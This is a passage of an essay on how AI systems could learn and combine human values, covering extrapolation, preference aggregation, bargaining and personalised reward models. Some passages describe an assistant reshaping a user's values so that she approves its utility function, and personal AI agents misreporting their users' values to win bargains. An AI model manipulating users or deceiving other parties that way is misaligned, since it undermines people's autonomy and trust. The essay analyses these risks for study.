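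When forming beliefs about facts, people who follow the rules of probability reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order. A designer could make Ana's reflection ignore order too, for instance by averaging the two results, but the average is 0.5, which is where she started.

Yudkowsky's rule offers a partial answer. The machine could decline to choose between Ana's novel and her partner and still protect both from her phone, since both versions of her agree about that. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that his possible selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to fill the universe with helium, so doing that would be a mistake by his standards. Some defenders of extrapolation go further and would be content with a random choice among the outcomes that careful reflection could produce, because they think most would be far better than the present.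 They may well be right about that, but accepting a random choice means giving up the claim that extrapolation discovers what Ana wants, since the draw would decide part of the answer.

### Who chooses the procedure

Someone has to specify how the extrapolation works, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone can do so without already taking sides.

A designer cannot work out which of a person's desires count from facts alone. Even with complete information, the person would still have to decide how to weigh her intuitions against a tidy theory, and whether to make up her mind when she is calm or when she is passionate. Scientists can justify a method by showing that it tends to reach the truth, but a subjectivist cannot justify a method of reflection this way, because on this view the method's result determines what is valuable.

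The designer could instead use the procedure Ana favours now, as Yudkowsky does when he refers to the people we wish we were. But she may be torn about how to reflect, just as she is torn about her evenings. This approach would also put her preferences about reflection beyond criticism, although people do make mistakes about how to reflect. For example, someone might happily agree to stare at a pattern of pixels that would rewrite their values. Harriet's wish to be rid of her malice also has no automatic authority over the malice, for the reason Watson gave against Frankfurt.

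Choosing a procedure by asking which one Ana would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because the designer already needs a procedure to find out. It is like telling a group to choose its voting system by using the best voting system. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. He may think of the novel as brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would say that it had helped him see the truth.

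One test is whether the same method would have persuaded him of any other view. If a speaker can convince people of anything, their agreement means little. But this test would not rule out the novel's influence, which depends on its content. It also counts against some attachments that most people want to keep, such as love of a home town.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are best thought of as advisers. Ana can consult them and trust some more than others, but eventually she has to choose, and her choice partly creates what she values. One of Carlsmith's friends worried that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self. If he is right, no amount of data or computing power would let a system finish learning Ana's values before she has made such choices.

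### Accepting a utility function

Ana would need a long time to check the utility function a system has learned before she could say whether she accepts it. Suppose the function scores her life on just 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether she writes and whether she sleeps well. These questions have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers. If she spent a minute on each combination, she would need two years without a break.

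In practice, she would have to judge a summary or a sample. If she checked 100 combinations chosen at random and agreed with the system about all of them, she could be 95% confident of agreeing with it about at least 97% of the rest. That would be excellent for most purposes, but a system that maximises the function does not pick combinations at random. It searches for the combination with the highest score, which may be highest because the score is wrong.

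People also differ in how much error they will accept. *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, Armstrong's proposal for combining one person's values, mentions that some people who believe only total welfare matters strongly prefer a theory that matches their view 100% to one that matches it 99.99%, so they might refuse a function that would hardly ever disappoint them.

Acceptance is also easy to produce. If nudging made Ana love her phone, she would accept a function that favoured scrolling, and she might be grateful to the assistant for showing her what she really liked. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap", because a process that completely changed someone's values could also make them approve of the process. A system that scores better when people agree with it has an incentive to do this.

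Ana's acceptance is informative only if she would have rejected a wrong description. A designer could test this by also showing Ana functions learned from other people. Suppose people accept their own function 95% of the time and a stranger's 76% of the time. If the system initially gave its function a 50% chance of being hers, her acceptance would raise this to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.76) ≈ 56%. The test would expose flattering descriptions that fit almost everybody, but it would not detect a system that had already changed Ana to fit its description.

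Armstrong discusses people who would reject any function at all, under the heading "You're not the boss of me!". They refuse on principle to let a machine tell them what they want, so whatever function it computes, they will say their values are something else. Even a perfect description of their values would fail, because it would include their determination to reject it.

Armstrong isn't sure that this is much of a problem. If a man objects equally to every description, his objection gives the system no reason to prefer one to another, so the system might as well ignore it. If he objects to some more than others, the system can try to reduce his objections and balance this against his other values. This is a sensible way to choose between descriptions. But the man may object to a machine running his life on the basis of any description, however accurate. Ana, too, could think that a function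 describes her perfectly and still not want anyone to maximise it.

Ratification therefore seems more useful as a safeguard than as proof that a function is right. The assistant has a strong reason to stop if Ana refuses, whatever the cause, but a weaker reason to go ahead if she accepts, especially if it has spent months with her before asking.

### The sadist

Some people may want terrible things and fully accept a description of themselves that includes those desires. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth takes people's values to be what they yearn for. In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai asked him to suppose that Dai were a sadist who loved torturing animals, and that everyone had taught him it was wrong. He asked whether, on Wentworth's account, he should follow their teaching only when it would let him torture more animals in the long run. Dai added that this conclusion would conflict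 with many people's intuitions and beliefs about morality, so Wentworth should be less confident of the account.

Wentworth replied that the sadist would have practical reasons for restraint, since other people hate to see animals suffer and the sadist would probably want to keep them as friends. But Wentworth accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should torture lots of them. He thought people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be the one true good.

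The theories in this debate disagree about what is wrong with the sadist's desire.

| View | Verdict on the sadist |
|---|---|
| Actual desires | Torture is good for him if it truly attracts him and doesn't frustrate more important desires |
| Idealised desires | It is good for him if the desire would survive full information and reflection |
| Smith | He has no reason to do it if fully rational people would not want to |
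| Street | He may have reason to do it, and others have reason to stop him |
| Objective list | It is not good for him, because cruelty is not among the things that make a life go well |

Heathwood defends the first verdict with the case of a terrorist who delights in the suffering of children. The terrorist's life is going well for him, but that isn't a good thing, and it gives nobody else a reason to help him. Heathwood thinks part of our outrage comes from the injustice of such a horrible person flourishing, an injustice that wouldn't exist if he weren't.

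Idealisation might remove the sadist's desire, for example if he has never really imagined what the animals feel. But he may know exactly what they feel and enjoy it for that reason, in which case full information would make the desire stronger.

Objective theories give the answer most people want. Raibley describes a typical one, on which knowledge, achievement, beauty and true friendship benefit people whether or not they want them. Ana's friendships would therefore stay on her assistant's list even if she stopped caring about them. Some philosophers combine the two approaches, so that people benefit only when they want or enjoy things worth enjoying. On either version, the sadist gains nothing from torture as such.

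These theories also have problems. Railton held that what is good for someone must be able to appeal to them, at least if they were rational and aware, and called any other view of their good "intolerably alienated". The combined versions satisfy this condition, but they do not easily explain what the items on the list have in common. Objective value also fits badly with the ordinary view that people may reasonably care about different things. Kirwin observes that if one person likes vanilla ice cream and another likes peanut butter, it would be strange to insist that one of them is mistaken. The biggest problem for a designer is that a system could not learn the list just by studying what people want. Someone would have to write it, or the system would have to work it out through moral philosophy.

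An objective theory also leaves out the main thing wrong with torturing animals, which is what it does to the animals. So does any theory of the sadist's own good, whether it counts the torture as good or bad for him. Even Wentworth said he would try to stop someone who wanted to harm others, while hoping that the person could otherwise live by his own values. Another participant suggested giving the sadist simulated animals and keeping him away from real ones.

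Dai's own approach is more cautious. He thinks both his feelings and what society has taught him may be sources of his real values, and he expects to need much more philosophy to decide what to keep from each. Until then, he wants to keep his options open and avoid anything that might turn out to be very bad, including both suppressing a strong desire and committing an atrocity. The sadist's assistant would have to weigh both risks. It could still help him later if his desire somehow proved acceptable, but it could not undo the torture.

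## Desires that conflict between people

When Ana and her partner each talk about "my values", they mean different things. Jessica Taylor, who debated Steiner about wanting, points out that the phrase is like "here" and "now", whose meanings depend on the speaker, the place and the time. Taylor thinks "human values" is similar. If octopuses had developed computers first, alignment researchers would be trying to build machines with octopus values.

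An assistant that serves only Ana can take "my values" to mean hers. If it also serves her partner, it has to make one plan for the week from two sets of values.

Taylor argues against trying to avoid conflicts between individuals' desires by learning the values of groups directly. In Taylor's example, aliens want to find out what humans value. They could study individuals or collective products such as legal codes, religious laws and internet protocols. A protocol may require one computer to answer another with a particular signal. That rule exists so that people who want different things can use the same network, and it doesn't express anyone's deep desire.

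Taylor also thinks group values can become empty. Suppose everyone claims to want the common good, and a system defines the common good as the average of what people claim to want. The system then learns that people want the common good but learns very little about what any of them would enjoy.

Groups may also have more reason than individuals to be hostile. Suppose 100 people compete for energy, and any of them can spend 1 unit to destroy 10 units of someone else's. The spender loses 1 unit while the other 99 lose an average of about 0.1 each, so the spender falls behind. If two teams compete instead, a team that spends 1 unit destroys 10 of its only rival's and pulls ahead. A reader mentioned evidence that individuals also harm each other at their own expense, which would weaken this argument. The argument about lost detail still seems right, but a system that learns from individuals also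 learns all their disagreements, and its designer has to decide how to handle them.

### Adding up people's utilities

One option is to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi defended this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem, as stated by Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, has three conditions:

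- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, which says which lotteries are better for everyone taken together, satisfies them too.
- If a lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking must then match a sum of people's utilities, for some choice of scale for each person.

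If two options are equally good overall whenever everyone is indifferent between them, expected utility theory leaves no room for a bonus for equality. Suppose one outcome gives Ana a utility of 1 and her partner 0, and another does the reverse. A fair coin toss between these outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so both would be indifferent between the toss and getting 0.5 each for certain. The toss and the equal split must therefore be equally good overall. Expected utility theory values the toss at the average of the two unequal outcomes, so the equal split's value must be exactly halfway between theirs.

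Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the unanimity condition. Another objection is that people can agree on a gamble because they disagree about the facts, as when two people both favour a bet because each is sure of winning it. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people have authority over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference.

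*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a hypothetical friendly AI and finds that the AI would maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, but that the weights could be almost anything. Someone who accepts the theorem still has to choose the weights, and choosing them fairly requires some way of comparing one person's gains with another's.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that people often compare how much satisfaction others would get from something. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will wonder which friend would enjoy it most. He suggests that psychological laws determine how much satisfaction a person gets from a situation, given their genes, education and experience. If we knew those laws, we could measure everyone's satisfaction on one scale. We can only guess roughly,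 and our guesses are worst for people from very different backgrounds, but Harsanyi thinks a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless.

He admits that some comparisons may be impossible. If a group of people say they greatly enjoy a very esoteric kind of abstract art, he may have no way to tell whether they do or are deceiving themselves. Ana's need for sleep can probably be compared with her partner's, much as two people's enjoyment of a meal can, but comparing her love of writing with her partner's wish for company may be closer to the abstract art example.

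### Voting

Suppose Ana, her partner and a visiting friend share an assistant that plans their Saturday evening. If the assistant cannot compare their utilities, it could use only their rankings, as most elections do.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Quiet night in | Dinner out | Film |
| Her partner | Dinner out | Film | Quiet night in |
| Their friend | Film | Quiet night in | Dinner out |

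Two of the three people prefer a quiet night to dinner, two prefer dinner to a film, and two prefer a film to a quiet night. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, like the stamp collector's. The assistant could hold a vote between two options and then another between the winner and the third, but the order would decide the result. The film wins if the first vote is between the quiet night and dinner, but they stay in if it is between dinner and the film.

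In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
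- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are more than two options, no method satisfies all five.

The theorem is less damaging when a designer knows something about people's preferences in advance. If three people vote on the temperature of a shared flat, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle of the three favourites wins. Preferences about how to spend an evening rarely follow this pattern.

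A designer could also require only strict preferences to be transitive in the collective ranking. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the remaining methods then all give a veto to each member of some group of people. Like Wentworth's committee of subagents, these methods turn down many good deals.

The most promising way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings. Arrow excluded the strength of people's preferences because he thought it made no sense to compare one person's utility with another's. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include such comparisons. This makes weighted sums possible again, but the designer then needs Harsanyi's common scale.

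### Bargaining

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, avoids measuring different people's desires on a common scale by asking what two rational people would agree to. His method needs a fallback, the outcome if they do not cooperate. Each person's gain is how much better an agreement is for them than the fallback, and the solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two gains.

Suppose that, without an agreement, Ana will spend three evenings a week on her phone, and that these evenings are worth 0 to both her and her partner. Her partner could keep her phone for an evening so that she can write, which is worth 4 to Ana and 0 to her partner. Or they could spend the evening together, which is worth 1 to Ana and 2 to her partner. They have to decide how to divide the three evenings between writing and time together.

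| Evenings together | Ana's gain | Her partner's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

The largest product comes from two evenings together and one more evening of writing, whereas the largest sum leaves no evenings together. But the size of the partner's unit is arbitrary. If we double every number in the partner's column, the largest sum comes from three evenings together, while the largest product still comes from two. Bargaining gives the same answer in either unit, so nobody has to decide whether Ana's 4 is more than her partner's 2.

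Nash derives the product from conditions on a fair bargain. No other available agreement may be better for both people. If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it must stay the choice. If the situation is symmetrical, both people must gain equally. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose units in which the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1.
2. No available agreement can then give the two more than 2 in total. If one did, a lottery between it and the agreement in step 1 could produce a larger product.
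3. Add imaginary agreements until the situation is symmetrical, without letting any total exceed 2. In this larger set, the fair bargain must give each person 1.
4. Remove the imaginary agreements. The chosen one is still available, so it stays the choice.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. If Bill gave only the book for the same three items, he would gain 18 and Jack would gain nothing. That trade has the higher total gain, 18 rather than 17, but Jack would have no reason to accept it.

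How well bargaining protects people from such trades depends on how good their fallback is, meaning what they would get without an agreement. Suppose that without one, Ana's partner could spend the three evenings with friends and would get 4 from doing so. Two evenings together would then leave the partner no better off than having no agreement, so the solution moves to three. The partner gets more from the agreement because they need it less, even though neither person's valuation of the evenings has changed.

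### One reward model for many people

Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback often fit one reward model to comparisons pooled from many raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if those raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result follows an implicit rule for combining preferences rather than the preferences of society.

| Response | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people | Average value |
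|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

If all raters choose the response they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so training favours A. Most people gain 0.1 from this and the rest lose 1.0. Ana's evenings gave the same 0.41, because the pooled data look exactly like the choices of one person who picks A three times out of five.

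*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case. A company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. Most of its customers are rich and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students could miss out on aid they need to afford college.

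Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in this way ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other responses, so it depends on what those responses are. Suppose we add a response C that everyone values at 0.1. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. B now comes first, although C is nobody's first choice and nobody has changed their mind about A or B, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

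Raters can exploit the rule by lying. If the majority claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first again. A system could remove the reason to lie by following one rater picked at random, but it would still choose A 60% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses this random-rater rule.

The connection to Borda counting does not hold if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Xiao and colleagues found in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) that training on human feedback then ranks every pair of responses as the majority does. In this example, C would no longer affect the result, but training would select A, which has the lower average value.

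Pooling ranks responses correctly when people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from data showing only which of two responses each person prefers. They add that ignoring strong preferences isn't always bad, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

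#### How much pooling can cost

The proof assumes that people choose without noise. Noise can help, because someone with a weak preference will often choose the response they like less. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 5, people in the majority would choose A over B only 62% of the time, while the minority would almost always choose B. A would win just 38% of comparisons. A wins more than half only if β is above about 16.

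Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this model to work out how badly a training method can serve people on average. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method does achieve, in the worst case. People's utilities run from 0 to 1. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

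(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5, and it approaches β/2 as β grows. More raters would not lower it. In the worst case, a small minority cares very strongly about one response and everyone else slightly prefers the others. The minority can at most choose its favourite every time, so beyond some point, stronger feelings barely affect the data. If the group sizes balance so that every response wins exactly half its comparisons, no method can identify the one the minority cares about.

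| Method | Distortion if training may change the model freely | Distortion if training must keep the model close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Grows exponentially with β, or has no limit at all |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

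Developers normally limit how far training can move a model, so the right-hand column is more relevant. Under such a limit, standard training can go badly wrong if raters mostly compare each of two responses with a third that the model can hardly ever give. Each response's score then reflects how it does against the third, and the scores may put the two in the wrong order.

Nash learning instead looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in direct comparisons. The name comes from Nash's work on equilibrium in games, not his theory of bargaining. Its worst-case guarantee is the best possible, but it would also choose A over B if raters were reliable enough for A to win most comparisons. The bounds do not show how large the loss is in products people use.

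Recording how long raters take to choose could reduce the loss. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this to estimate average value without bias, assuming a standard psychological model of how people decide. In the example, the majority would hesitate between A and B, while the minority would quickly choose B. But raters may also hesitate because a response is long or because they are interrupted.

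Another approach is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. With a model that predicted ranges, comparing responses by the low end of each range reduced this to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. The conflict came from giving raters two different sets of instructions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about conflicts between people.

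A system that knows something about its users can also give them different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to achieve the best possible worst-case bound on distortion for many overlapping groups at once. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. With A and B, a system that could tell the two groups apart would give everyone their favourite, for an average value of 1.0. Giving people different answers works for coffee and for many questions to a chatbot, but not for Ana and her partner, because they can't spend the same Thursday both together and apart.

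### Whether people would agree after reflection

The choice of method would matter much less if enough thought led people to want the same things. Coherent extrapolated volition depends partly on such agreement, since it acts only where people's extrapolated wishes are consistent.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect such convergence. He starts from the familiar worry that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values might fill the universe with something worthless (the standard example is paperclips). The same worry applies to people, because their values also differ slightly. If small differences are fatal, most people may be "paperclippers" relative to each other.

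Some of these differences are already visible. Yudkowsky thinks a future would lose all value if it repeated one perfect experience forever, or if people lived in simulations with no contact with reality. Carlsmith has friends who would accept such futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both would give medicine to a sick child, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. The writer Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share stations through the middle of a city and end on opposite sides of the map.

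Many desires are also partial to particular people. Bob wants good things for himself and Sally wants them for herself, so they could understand each other perfectly and still want different things.

One reply is that people share bodies, genes and ways of thinking, so their values should stay closer to each other's than to a machine's. Carlsmith accepts that people's values start closer together, but says nobody has shown that they start close enough to converge. He calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Michael Smith's evidence from past moral agreement is a partial defence, but that agreement was about familiar situations, so it is little evidence of convergence in the unfamiliar ones that Alexander compares to the ends of train lines.

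Another reply is that selfish desires are limited. Once Bob has everything he wants for himself, he may be happy for the rest of the universe to go to other people's projects. This seems plausible for food and housing but not for status, which Bob can have only if others have less. Carlsmith also asks why designers could not give an AI limited desires too, if limited desires solve the problem for people.

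A commenter on the essay objected that if sharing the world with powerful beings who have different values is bad for us, then ordinary population growth should be too, since every new person reduces our share of power. The commenter doubted that life would be better with 800 million people than with 8 billion. This is a good argument against fearing everyone who disagrees with us. But those 8 billion people trade with one another and keep one another in check, whereas the original worry was about one agent who could rearrange everything without asking.

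Carlsmith largely accepts that distinction. He expects that many people with absolute power would do far better than paperclips, and he thinks the question sets an unreasonably high standard. People have never had a communal utility function. They live together partly through shared norms and partly because nobody is strong enough to impose a single plan. He therefore suggests treating alignment less as a problem of values and more as a problem of the balance of power.

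### A separate AI for each person

One way to preserve a balance of power is to give each person their own AI, which learns only that person's desires and bargains with other people's AIs. Ana's assistant and her partner's could take seconds to find the division with two evenings together, and could renegotiate it next month if either person's desires changed. Nobody would have to measure both people's desires on a common scale or write a utility function for the household. The assistants could also settle thousands of small matters that people don't have time to discuss.

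Nash's theory shows what bargaining between personal AIs would need. He assumes that the bargainers are equally skilled, that each fully knows the other's tastes, and that neither can affect the other without the other's consent. Personal AIs would not automatically meet any of these conditions.

If the assistants don't know each other's users, they can gain by lying. Suppose Ana's assistant claims that an evening with her partner is worth −2 to her, when it is really worth 1. The largest product then comes from one evening together instead of two. Ana's real gain rises from 6 to 9, and her partner's falls from 4 to 2. The partner's assistant has the same incentive to exaggerate, and if both do, both users may end up with a worse plan than honesty would have produced. Checking claims about desires would help, but it would face all the problems of inferring desires.

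An AI also changes what its user can get without an agreement. In the original bargain, Ana needed her partner to look after her phone. If her assistant can lock it, she can write on all three evenings without her partner's help, which is worth 12 to her. Each evening she spent with her partner instead would now make her worse off by 3, and her partner has nothing to offer in return. Only Ana has gained, although the bargaining procedure is as fair as before.

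Differences in bargaining power could be much larger between strangers. A landlord with an excellent AI and fifty applicants for a flat would have a large advantage over a tenant who has a free AI and must move by Friday. Redistributing money or guaranteeing everyone the same quality of AI would reduce such inequalities, but someone would have to decide on these measures outside the bargaining. Having many AIs instead of one dictator does not protect people who have nothing to trade. Carlsmith worries about this extreme case, in which some parties are so weak that the others gain nothing by including them.

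Agreements can also harm people who take no part in them. Ana's neighbours could agree to hold a party every Thursday, which suits them but ruins her best evening for writing. Her assistant could join the negotiations, but if every affected person has a veto, the neighbours may never hold a party. Young children, animals and people who are not yet born would have nobody to bargain for them unless others appointed someone.

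The hardest conflicts are about how other people live. Sen proved that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting people decide some matters for themselves. Suppose Ana and her partner are deciding whether one of them will use a new social media app. Her partner thinks it is harmful, especially for Ana. Ana would like to use it, but she would like it even more if her partner loosened up and used it instead. Both would therefore rather the partner use it than Ana, but if each decides for themselves, Ana will use it and her partner won't.

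| Person | Most preferred | Second | Least preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her partner uses it | Ana uses it | Nobody uses it |
| Her partner | Nobody uses it | Her partner uses it | Ana uses it |

If Ana and her partner each decide only about their own phone, Ana will use the app and her partner won't. Yet both would prefer the reverse. Two bargaining assistants would therefore arrange for her partner, who dislikes the app, to use it so that Ana, who enjoys it, does not. Many people would think that neither should have had a say in the other's choice, even though both prefer the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sen thought even the demand to follow unanimous preferences might be morally excessive.

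People can have desires about each other that no agreement could satisfy all at once. A reader asked Taylor whether an AI could be aligned with both players in a game of chess. Taylor answered that both players also want to play by the rules, and that each wants to win only within them. The reader replied that somebody still has to lose, and Taylor accepted this.

Taylor suggests more broadly that people should pursue their own values within laws they could also want others to follow. For example, a rule that each person decides about their own phone would prevent the strange deal over the app. But Ana and her partner would have to adopt the rule before their assistants started to bargain, and they might disagree about what else is a person's own business, including how Ana spends her evenings.

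## How well systems learn one person's preferences

A personal AI can bargain for Ana only if it has learned what she wants, rather than what a typical user wants. Researchers have several ways to fit a model to an individual, and some have tested their methods on more than a thousand real people.

The simplest method is to describe the person to a language model. A developer puts Ana's profile, past answers or history into the prompt, adds a new question and tells the model to answer as she would. The developer does not optimise any parameters for Ana, so the model's prediction mixes the information about her in the prompt with what it had already learned about people in general.

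### A reward model with a hidden variable for each user

Standard training on human feedback fits a single scoring function to everyone's comparisons. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) add a hidden variable *z*, a list of numbers that represents whatever makes users' choices differ.

The method needs several comparisons from the same user. One network, the encoder, turns them into a probability distribution over *z*. Another network gives each response *s* a score *r(s, z)*, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts these personal scores into choice probabilities. Training adjusts both networks to maximise, on average over users,

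E[log P(the user's choice | z)] − KL(q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the model predicts the user's choices well. The second measures how far q, the encoder's distribution for this user, is from p, the distribution assumed before there is any data on the user. Subtracting it discourages the encoder from inferring too much from a few choices. A new user can then personalise the reward model by answering two to eight questions.

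Comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, so one user's scores can be on a much larger scale than another's. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to the others. This average is between 0 and 1 and is equivalent to a Borda count with a single voter. The replacement makes training easier, but a mild preference that someone always acts on gets the same number as a strong one.

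The main language tests used artificial users. One type always chose the response rated higher for helpfulness, and the other chose the one rated higher for honesty. With GPT-2, a small early language model, the method predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. The test kept only pairs on which the two types disagreed, so a single model could hardly have beaten 50%. With four types, the method predicted 61.5% of choices and the single model 53.5%.

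Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the hidden variable, *z*, often goes unused. The reward network can predict many choices from the text alone, so training may lead it to ignore *z* and give every user the same scores. This happened when they tested Poddar and colleagues' method on four types of user with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The method predicted 57.1% of choices, slightly fewer than a single reward model (57.4%).

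To fix this, they invent an opposite for each user, who makes the reverse choice in every pair, and train the encoder to give the two people mirror-image values of *z*. Accuracy rose to 62.2%, which is still modest given that each user follows one fixed rule. Neither set of tests included anyone like Ana, who sometimes regrets her choices and may change her mind.

### Weights on named values

Ana could not check a list of hidden numbers. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a way to learn how much weight a person gives to named values, such as efficiency and sustainability.

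1. People compare trips on one value at a time, and say how much better one trip is than the other. Training fits a reward function to each value that reproduces these comparisons.
2. The system observes the routes that one person takes. Inverse reinforcement learning adjusts the weights on the values until a simulated traveller with those weights uses each road about as often as the person does.

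The system outputs a short list of weights. Suppose a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is less efficient.

Weights like these are easy to misread because they depend on the units. If the system measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve, and the city route would score higher under the same weights, at −4.6 against −4.8.

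Named values make it easier to ask for a person's approval. Ana could look at a list that weighted relaxation at 0.5, writing at 0.3 and her partner at 0.2, and say it was wrong. But the method assumes people choose rationally according to these weights, so it would treat her three evenings on the phone as proof that she values what the phone gives her. It can represent a conflict between her values only as a trade-off she has already settled.

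*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that learns weights for groups of people. Each person compares courses of action by each value separately and also overall. The algorithm alternates between sorting people into groups and re-estimating each group's weights. It produces a shared definition of each value and, for each group, a set of weights and a way of acting that suits the group.

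The tests used 15 simulated firefighters, who weighed professional caution against saving lives at any cost, and 28 simulated drivers, who weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The groups' weights reproduced 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8% of the drivers', compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for an earlier algorithm. The simulated people had fixed weights, so the tests show that the method can find such weights where they exist, but not whether Ana has any.

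### What people ask of an AI system

Both papers on named values assume that people largely agree about what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Evidence from PRISM, a 2024 dataset, casts doubt on this assumption. PRISM contains survey answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, along with their conversations with language models. One question asked them to write two to five sentences as if telling an AI system how to behave.

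Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the replies by the values they mentioned. One researcher coded all of them and another independently coded a tenth. The two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendly help at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and safety at 21%. The replies averaged 40 words, so someone who didn't mention politeness may well want it.

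Disagreements among people who raised the same subject are better evidence that preferences vary. About 15% mentioned whether an AI system should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not and the rest had mixed feelings. Another 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a system will say or do. Of this group, 65% were in favour and 23% were against.

People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted claims they thought political correctness suppresses. Two users could therefore give truthfulness the same weight and still need different answers.

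A personal model could settle some of these disagreements by being warm with one user and impersonal with another, but not the dispute over guardrails, because guardrails partly protect people other than the user. Many participants also attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it, that they could not express by choosing between two responses.

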